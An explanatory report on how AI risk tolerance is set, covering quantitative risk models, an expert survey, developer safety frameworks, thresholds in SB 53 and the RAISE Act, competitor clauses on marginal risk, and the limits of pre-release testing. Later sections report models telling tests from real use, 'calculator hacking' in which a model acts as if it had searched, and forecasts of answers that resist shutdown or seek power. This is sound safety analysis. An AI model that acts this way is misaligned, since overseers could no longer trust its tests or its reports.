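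The summary for each group of scenarios reports the highest risk level, not the total. This stops an average from hiding a serious danger. But a system with one scenario at level 4 gets the same summary as a system with 50 such scenarios, so the summary can't show whether many moderate risks add up to an unacceptable one. Readers have to judge that from a separate table, which counts the scenarios in each combination of bands.

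#### Nine models of cyberattacks

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calls for estimates that can be compared directly with a risk threshold, such as 90% confidence that a model with a certain test score will cause more than $1 billion in expected damage a year. It also argues that testing capabilities one at a time can mislead, because two abilities that cause little concern separately may be dangerous together.

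*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware and attacks on infrastructure. Each model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.

Suppose 50 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raised each of the four quantities by half, the damage would be about five times as high:

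$10 million × 1.5⁴ ≈ $51 million

The researchers first used reports on past attacks and expert review to estimate the quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then estimated how each quantity would change for attackers using AI with given scores on two tests of hacking ability. For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts made estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts to produce estimates for many more cases. Finally, they drew repeatedly at random from the estimates to find a range for total damage.

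In seven of the nine models, the best AI of the time increased the expected damage. The estimates rose much further for AI that could reliably complete every task in the two tests. None of the four quantities explained most of the increase across the models, and AI seemed to allow more attacks as well as better ones.

These estimates have large errors. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their estimates also varied more as the test tasks became harder. The language models predicted a lower total risk than the humans and were more confident, particularly about very capable AI, where a mistake would matter most. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that other experts could identify specific points of disagreement.

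#### A survey of 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, experts who knew the subject divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. They did this once assuming nobody took new measures against AI risks, and once assuming practical and cost-effective measures were taken.

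Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy. The table gives results for the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures (95% interval) | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
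| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no new measures were taken. With practical measures, all 24 risks remained at 5% or more, and five remained above 10%, including environmental harm and the combined risk of inequality and unemployment.

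Saeri and colleagues say that many systems of risk management would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is about 1 in 48 a year, roughly a hundred times HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people at an industrial site. The comparison is rough because HSE's limit applies to one site and counts only deaths. Several of the experts' catastrophes could involve huge financial losses and few deaths, so the 21.5% figure is not an estimate of the chance that AI will kill a million people.

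The intervals in the table show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not whether the experts are right. Some participants had put themselves forward, and all chose which risks they knew enough about to rate, so they may be more worried than other specialists. Earlier studies found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. The scale also has a gap between $10 billion, where "severe" losses stop, and $100 billion, where "catastrophic" ones begin.

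The survey did not cover the cost of reducing each risk, so the ranking can't show which risks developers may leave alone. Saeri and colleagues point out that a moderate risk may be very easy to fix.

### How developers scored on defining a tolerance

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the French organisation SaferAI, published scores for 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

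Every developer scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored under 10%. Meta scored highest because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

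None of the companies combined severity with probability. xAI gave a figure for how bad an outcome has to be, but did not state whether it would accept a 1% chance of that outcome or only a one in a million chance. Stelling and colleagues found almost no sign that developers had asked the public or outside experts how much risk to accept. No developer set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Some frameworks define acceptable risk partly by what competitors do.

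These scores cover only what the frameworks commit the companies to, so a developer with careful but unpublished practices would score badly. The scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write one of the frameworks. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, after the assessment. But the finding that the frameworks state no probability doesn't depend on fine judgements, and OpenAI's 2026 framework doesn't state one either.

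### Below the lowest threshold

The laws that now use thresholds to mark where a risk becomes intolerable don't support the conclusion that any risk below the threshold is acceptable.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

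- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

The 50-person threshold determines which risks a developer must cover in its framework. It does not make 49 deaths acceptable, because the Act leaves a developer's other legal duties in place, including liability for negligence. The definition also excludes some harms above the threshold. If a model's bad advice to a hospital led to 60 deaths in one night, the incident would probably not count, because bad medical advice is not on the definition's list.

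HSE's criterion for industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency, so an operator can compare an estimate with the limit. SB 53 describes the risk only as "foreseeable and material". The law requires developers to address that risk but leaves them to judge how much of it to accept.

New York's legislature chose a different number in the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act). As passed in June 2025, the act applied to harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. Legislators moved between 100 and 50 so easily that the number was probably a way of deciding which risks justify extra documentation, rather than a considered judgement of how many deaths society should tolerate.

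A draft federal bill that Anthropic published in October 2026 also contains severity thresholds, which restrict when the federal government could use one of its powers under the bill. A harm below those thresholds would not become lawful for that reason.

#### Orphan risks

Andrew Maynard, a risk researcher at Arizona State University, uses the term "orphan risks" for dangers that organisations tend to neglect because they are hard to measure or fall outside the usual rules. Examples include people's loss of control over their own decisions and the erosion of trust. Frontier safety frameworks leave out many such risks. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the 12 developers monitored only two to four areas of risk, and most did not explain why they left out the others.

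A safety framework may leave out a risk for reasons other than low severity. OpenAI tracks a capability under its 2025 framework only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm that built up slowly and that society could still correct would fail the last condition, however many people it affected. Similarly, Murray and colleagues don't claim that their quantitative method works for diffuse risks that develop over time, such as disruption of the job market.

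The experts in the Delphi survey did not consider such risks minor. They gave false information almost the same average severity as weapons and cyberattacks, and placed concentration of power between them. Over-reliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 20th for severity, but eighth when all the experts named the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed something the experts cared about.

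Developers reply that they handle these risks under other policies. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many harms below its definition of severe, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get enough attention. When it removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, it cited its ban on using its products for political campaigning, its investigations of influence operations, and its rules for model behavior. It also studies how its products affect users' emotional well-being.

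This is a reasonable way to divide the work. Few people would want the team that assesses biological weapons to spend its time on advice about minor ailments, and a rule against bad medical advice may protect the health assistant's users better than a capability threshold would. The reply shows that OpenAI has not simply accepted the lesser harms. But moving a risk to another policy also removes it from the procedure that requires the company to report on its safeguards, assess the residual risk and withhold the model if that risk is too high. A usage policy can forbid political manipulation without specifying how much of it would require OpenAI to change or withdraw the model.

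## Accepting a hazard because other AI systems already pose it

Some developers' frameworks let the company weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. The argument is that if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, one more model may make little difference. This argument relies on marginal risk, the risk a system adds, rather than absolute risk, the total risk it poses regardless of other systems.

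The argument that other AI systems already pose a hazard works better for deliberate misuse than for accidents. An attacker who can't get help from one chatbot can try another, so a safeguard at one company may achieve little. But patients who get correct dosing advice from a health assistant have no such reason to switch. If the assistant gives a wrong dose and every rival product makes the same mistake, withdrawing it might help nobody, but correcting it would protect all its users. Because the developer could correct the assistant, the rivals' mistakes don't justify leaving the fault in place.

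### The debate on open models

Marginal risk became a common term in AI policy during the debate on open models. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then run the model, remove its safeguards or alter it, and it cannot be recalled.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that a dangerous answer from an open model proves little unless researchers also check what an attacker could do without it. They proposed six steps:

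1. Describe the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models.
3. Identify the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of how much open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defences could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) concluded that existing research could not establish how much risk open models add to that of existing technologies for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. That is a reason to doubt confident claims of danger, but it doesn't establish that the added risk is small.

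The framework also left open which baseline to measure added risk against. Analysts could compare an open model with older technology, such as search engines, or with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. An open model might add a lot of risk compared with search engines but almost none compared with closed models.

Kapoor and colleagues wrote mainly about how researchers and policymakers should assess a whole class of models. A company that applies the same reasoning to its own release has a financial interest in the answer, and it can change its model whatever its competitors do.

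### Anthropic's exception for competitors, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was based on absolute risk. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

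The 2023 policy had one narrow exception, for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic gave the example of a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI would help with defence. The company would loosen its restrictions only after consulting governments, and would explain its case publicly as far as possible.

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it no longer required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic might now lower its own requirements if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. It promised that in such a case it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

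Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the general rule, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that rule. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It made the change as a precaution, acknowledging that the situation it feared, in which careless developers overtake a careful one that has paused, had not yet arisen.

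In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

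Anthropic could have kept its old promise by defining the higher levels of protection loosely enough to meet them easily. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, still contains some commitments to delay, which depend on what competitors are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
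| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
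| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt for the same cost or less | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

The table does not cover a close race in which some competitors have weak safeguards. Anthropic does not commit to delaying in that case, although it may well be the most dangerous one. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and in the current policy it adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Unlike the 2023 policy, this does not settle the decision in advance.

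### Conditions on using the argument

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy defines marginal-risk analysis as arguing that the risks from the company's own systems are relatively lower, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The policy limits how Anthropic may use this argument.

Anthropic must admit when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total. This matters because a company could otherwise publish only the smaller number. If Anthropic finds that systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its published Risk Report must also cover:

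- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors';
- how those comparisons affected its assessment;
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or building better ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a Risk Report and then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. If marginal-risk analysis plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

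This is a check on the executives, but the policy doesn't define a major role or state who decides whether the argument has played one. It also doesn't require anyone outside the company's governance to agree. Anthropic must obtain an external review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk.

#### The 2026 Risk Reports

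Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, rated four kinds of catastrophic risk as low or very low. Anthropic concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test because the risks were low and because staying among the leading developers let it do useful things, such as making safety practices easier for others to copy. It judged the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to be low in both marginal and absolute terms, though with substantial uncertainty.

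In that report, "absolute" risk meant the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. Suppose Anthropic and four other companies have equally dangerous models. Anthropic's safeguards stop 99% of attempted attacks, and the other companies have no safeguards. Anthropic's marginal risk is low because attackers can use the other models. Its absolute risk is also low, because it is calculated as if all five companies stopped 99% of attacks. But the actual risk to the public is high. Version 3.4 refers to the risk imposed industry-wide "by AI systems such as ours", which could mean either the hypothetical risk or the actual one.

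Low ratings also have to be credible. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of the February report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support the "very low" rating.

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in its August *Risk Report* (2026). Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the discussion of both absolute and marginal risk, but complained that "very low", "low" and "medium" seemed to have no strict definition.

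That gap affects the rules on marginal risk, because Anthropic has to make the extra disclosures only if it has judged the industry-wide risk to be high. Without that judgement, the requirement never applies. Anthropic's ratings in August were still low.

### Competitor clauses at other companies

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar exception. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

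The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but may only slow it. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards to stop 60% and still be more protective than the rival. If another rival then released a model whose safeguards stopped only 20%, OpenAI could go down to 30%. The condition on overall risk might not prevent this, because attackers would already be using the weaker models.

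Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, since they do much less good if only some developers use them. It also states that the company's adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

Meta's 2025 framework includes the comparison in its risk threshold. It treats a risk as critical if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot mitigate that risk. Under a literal reading, a model would stop meeting this definition as soon as a competitor's model could enable the same scenario, even if no safeguard had improved.

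These clauses differ most in what a company must do before relaxing its safety requirements. OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than those of the careless competitor, while Anthropic must explain its reasoning and, when the argument that others already pose the hazard is important to its decision, get approval from its board and trust. Neither clause sets a level of total risk above which the company may no longer use that argument.

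### Fixed and moving baselines

A company can make the same model look dangerous or harmless by changing what it compares the model with. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for High biological capability is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's current threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covers a model that could replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists a weapons programme would otherwise have to recruit. According to a footnote, "otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

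Both baselines are fixed, so they don't rise as AI improves. With a moving baseline, a developer compares each model with whatever is available at the time. If every new release adds 5% to the risk posed by the previous one, and the developer accepts any increase of up to 10%, the developer will accept every release even as the total risk keeps growing.

| Release | Risk (original model = 100) | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the original |
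|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 110 | 5% | 10.25% |
| 5 | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 163 | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 208 | 5% | 108% |

All 15 releases pass with a moving baseline, although the risk has more than doubled, whereas the second release already fails if the baseline is fixed. The same drift can occur when the FDA clears each medical device by comparing it with an earlier one, but AI developers release new models far more often.

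A comparison with a fixed baseline, such as 2021, measures how far the danger has grown, but it may be a poor guide to what one company's safeguard would achieve today. If every free chatbot already explains something that was hard to find in 2021, one company's refusal to explain it protects almost nobody and inconveniences students and researchers.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several large developers, has drafted a system for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do things its safeguards should prevent. The draft compares the help an attacker gains with what current tools already offer, so the baseline moves as those tools change. This is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, since one that reveals widely available information is less urgent. But the rating of an unchanged jailbreak can fall because a competitor has released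 a less protected model. A company that used the rating to decide which jailbreaks to leave unfixed would accept more risk each time that happened.

A company can also use both a fixed and a moving baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021 to decide whether it needs strong safeguards, but its competitor clause lets it weaken those safeguards in response to what rivals have released since. OpenAI could therefore identify a model as dangerous under the fixed baseline and still weaken its safeguards.

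#### Measuring the pace of AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research had a similar problem. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. By version 3.4, progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.

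Suppose AI research used to advance at 10 units a year. New ideas have become harder to find, so the pace would now be 5 units without AI tools, but with them it remains 10. AI has doubled the pace from what it would otherwise be, but has not raised it above its historical level. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that it would not count such a case as crossing the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration and steady progress might just continue. This is a sensible test for acceleration, but it can miss how much of the research already depends on AI.

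#### Percentages of an uncertain risk

Even a fixed baseline may be too uncertain for a percentage increase to mean much. According to Mowshowitz, the August Risk Report discusses estimates of the chance of a biological catastrophe, ranging from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. A model that raised the risk by 10% would add 1 in 200,000 at the low end and 1 in 500 at the high end. A developer could accurately describe both as "a 10% increase in marginal risk", although the second is 400 times the first.

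### When five models each add nothing

Suppose five companies offer interchangeable models, and attackers with access to any one of them would kill an average of 10 people a year. If one company withdraws its model, attackers switch to another, and the average stays at 10. Each company can therefore correctly claim that its marginal risk is zero. The five marginal risks add up to zero, but withdrawing all five models would save 10 lives a year.

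The result also depends on the order of release. The first company added all 10 deaths, and the next four added none. A rule based on marginal risk would have blocked the first model and allowed the others, so each company would have a reason to wait for another to release first.

Parfit's account of joint harm avoids this result by considering what the companies do together. On this account, an act can be wrong because it is part of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. But the account doesn't settle what a company should do when the other four refuse to cooperate and withdrawing alone would still save nobody.

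Real models are rarely interchangeable. Suppose each company's safeguards independently have a 10% chance of failing against a determined attacker, who tries all five models. The attacker's chance of getting help is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If one company withdraws its model, the chance falls to:

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

That company adds about 7 percentage points to the attacker's chance of success, so it should not claim to add no risk just because competitors exist. But if one of the other four had no safeguards, the attacker would always succeed, whatever this company did. The argument is therefore much stronger when a competitor's model is equally capable, equally easy to obtain and almost unprotected. OpenAI's requirement to rigorously confirm the facts addresses the first two of these conditions only if it includes checking how attackers would actually use the rival model.

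### The case for competing, and the objections

Anthropic's main defence is that AI safety is a collective-action problem, in which companies can't achieve alone what they could achieve together. If a careful developer paused and the others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would also lose influence over policy and the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead".

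Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if a careful developer continues, 12% if it stops alone, and 4% if every developer stops until better safeguards are ready. A company that controls only its own conduct has a good reason to continue, because continuing is less risky than stopping alone, and both are real alternatives in Hansson's sense.

But the comparison shows only which of one company's two options is less dangerous. Both might be far above any limit the public would tolerate, so the comparison doesn't make 10% acceptable. If a chemical plant exceeded HSE's limits, HSE would not let it keep running just because closing it might send customers to a worse plant. A government can also require all the developers to stop or improve their safeguards, which a company can't do, so the risks from other companies are not "unavoidable" to a government.

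Anthropic partly accepts this. Its policy recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers, and that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. Anthropic must also report its efforts to encourage regulation, which is meant to stop it from using weak rules as an excuse while doing nothing to change them.

#### Whether the competitors' risk is independent

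The calculation also assumes that the careful developer's decision doesn't make its competitors more dangerous. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged several ways it might. Competitors can train on the outputs of Anthropic's models, learn from its methods, or attract more investment because Anthropic has shown that AI is profitable. Anthropic called these effects a meaningful caveat to its conclusion that the risks were low.

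Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 12% if Anthropic alone stops and 10% if it stays in the race. If staying also speeds up the other companies enough to raise that 10% to 13%, stopping is safer. A narrow marginal analysis would leave out this effect because it takes competitors' models as given, even though they exist in their current form partly because of Anthropic.

Anthropic replied that faster development might also reduce some risks, for example by keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states. It did not claim to know which effect was larger. Mowshowitz thinks competitors, especially OpenAI, push harder when they fall behind. He accepts that some of Anthropic's benefits are real but doubts that the company can judge objectively whether they outweigh this effect.

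#### Whether a conditional promise is worth anything

Another objection, made by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), is that people had relied on Anthropic's earlier commitments, and that breaking them made it harder for AI companies and governments to coordinate in future. Coordination is the solution that the collective-action argument proposes, and companies have little reason to keep their promises if they expect others to drop theirs under pressure.

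Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with announcing the change before the old rule forced a decision. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the new version, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers ambitious goals. A promise that a company will certainly abandon gives the public false assurance, so replacing it with an honest goal may be an improvement. But this also removes the consequences of breaking a promise, one of the few things that might make a company stop when stopping is expensive.

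In a second essay on version 3, Mowshowitz pointed out that if Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations describe what is needed to keep the world safe, then any developer that does less is, by Anthropic's own account, not doing enough. Anthropic answers that it can't achieve industry-wide safety alone. That is plausible for some safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the most capable states, but Anthropic can meet its recommended standard for others, including monitoring its own staff and models, even if competitors don't.

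## Small and rare harms across a billion users

The harm an AI model does depends on how many people use it and on what its rivals already offer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. HSE wrote its risk limits for factories and power stations, which expose far fewer people.

### A one-in-a-million risk at different scales

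Suppose a health assistant has a billion users, and its advice gives each of them a one in a million chance of dying in a given year. That is at the edge of the region HSE calls broadly acceptable. The expected number of deaths is:

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 a year

A thousand deaths a year is about three a day, scattered across many countries. None of them might be part of a "single incident" with more than 50 victims, the kind that California's SB 53 covers. They would not be noticeable in national statistics either. At a death rate of 8 per 1,000, about 8 million of the billion users would die that year anyway, so the assistant would raise the total by about 1 in 8,000. To detect the harm, someone would have to trace individual deaths back to the assistant's advice.

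HSE's limit, like the American cancer objective for nuclear plants, does not depend on how many people are exposed. If a regulator instead capped total deaths at 10 a year, the developer with a billion users would have to keep each user's annual risk below 1 in 100 million.

Britain's cost test does take account of scale, because the benefit of correcting a model grows with the number of users while the cost stays about the same. Suppose the assistant's bad skin advice gives one user in 10,000 a rash each year, and a fix costs £80,000. The table uses HSE's value of £530 for a minor illness and a disproportion factor of 3, and counts only the first year's benefit.

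| Users | Rashes a year | Value of preventing them | Most the developer must spend | Is the fix compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | £530 | £1,590 | No |
| 1 million | 100 | £53,000 | £159,000 | Yes |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | £53 million | £159 million | Yes |

A small developer could therefore leave the fault in place while a large one could not, although each user faces the same risk of the same mild harm.

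### What a clean test result leaves open

Before release, a developer has to estimate these rates from tests. If a model fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% confidence upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000, so a billion conversations could still contain up to 300,000 failures.

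The true number could also be zero. But the developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that a billion conversations would produce no more than 1,000 failures.

This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does with real users. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked one of the company's models to identify which transcripts came from tests (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but about 5% of real conversations.

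Williams and colleagues therefore tested new models on real conversations. They took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real traffic to see how accurate their forecasts were.

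Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2. Over a billion conversations, that is 352,000 cases instead of the predicted 17,000. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might fix.

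For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. When a rate changed by at least half, though, they were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

Simulations are still likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%, yet a billion real conversations would contain about 100 cases.

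### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that had not yet happened in testing. They relied on the fact that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that gets a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. Researchers can measure that chance by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to words.

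The researchers measured this chance for each prompt in a small test set and found a regular pattern in how it grew among the riskiest prompts. If the chance is written as a power of ten, such as 10⁻⁸, the exponent shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of prompts goes up tenfold. In this invented example, the exponent halves at each step.

| Riskiest prompt out of | Chance of a harmful answer | How the developer knows |
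|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ (1 in 100 million) | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² (1 in 100) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ (1 in 10) | Forecast |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁰·⁵ (about 1 in 3) | Forecast |

A developer who tested only 1,000 prompts would probably see no harmful answers, but could predict that a much larger group of users would find a prompt that often produces them.

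Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A low forecast gives a developer false confidence. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down.

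Jones and colleagues assumed that real users would send the same kinds of prompts as the test set, and that attackers would not adapt to the model's answers. They also based each forecast on only the ten riskiest prompts, so an unlucky sample could distort it. They checked forecasts for groups of prompts at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, but a billion conversations is a million times larger than a set of 1,000 tests. They expect the pattern to hold at larger scales, but checking this would mean generating millions or billions of prompts.

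In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate in stages how often a model does something rare, such as writing an absurdly long answer. They first find a length that a modest share of answers exceed, then look among similar prompts for still longer answers, and so on. If one answer in ten passes at each of four stages, the final probability is 1 in 10,000. This took as few as 200 test prompts, whereas ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands to get a precise figure.

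But Eshra and colleagues drew the prompts from an artificial distribution that they built using another model's vocabulary. They say their figures are useful for comparing models under the same conditions and do not estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use. A developer could use the figures to choose which fault to fix first, but not to calculate how many of a billion users it would affect.

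### Signs of mental distress among ChatGPT users

Once a model is in use, its developer can look for problems in real conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of serious distress in a given week. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's chief executive, whom Raicu cites in *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

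| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including less explicit signs |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

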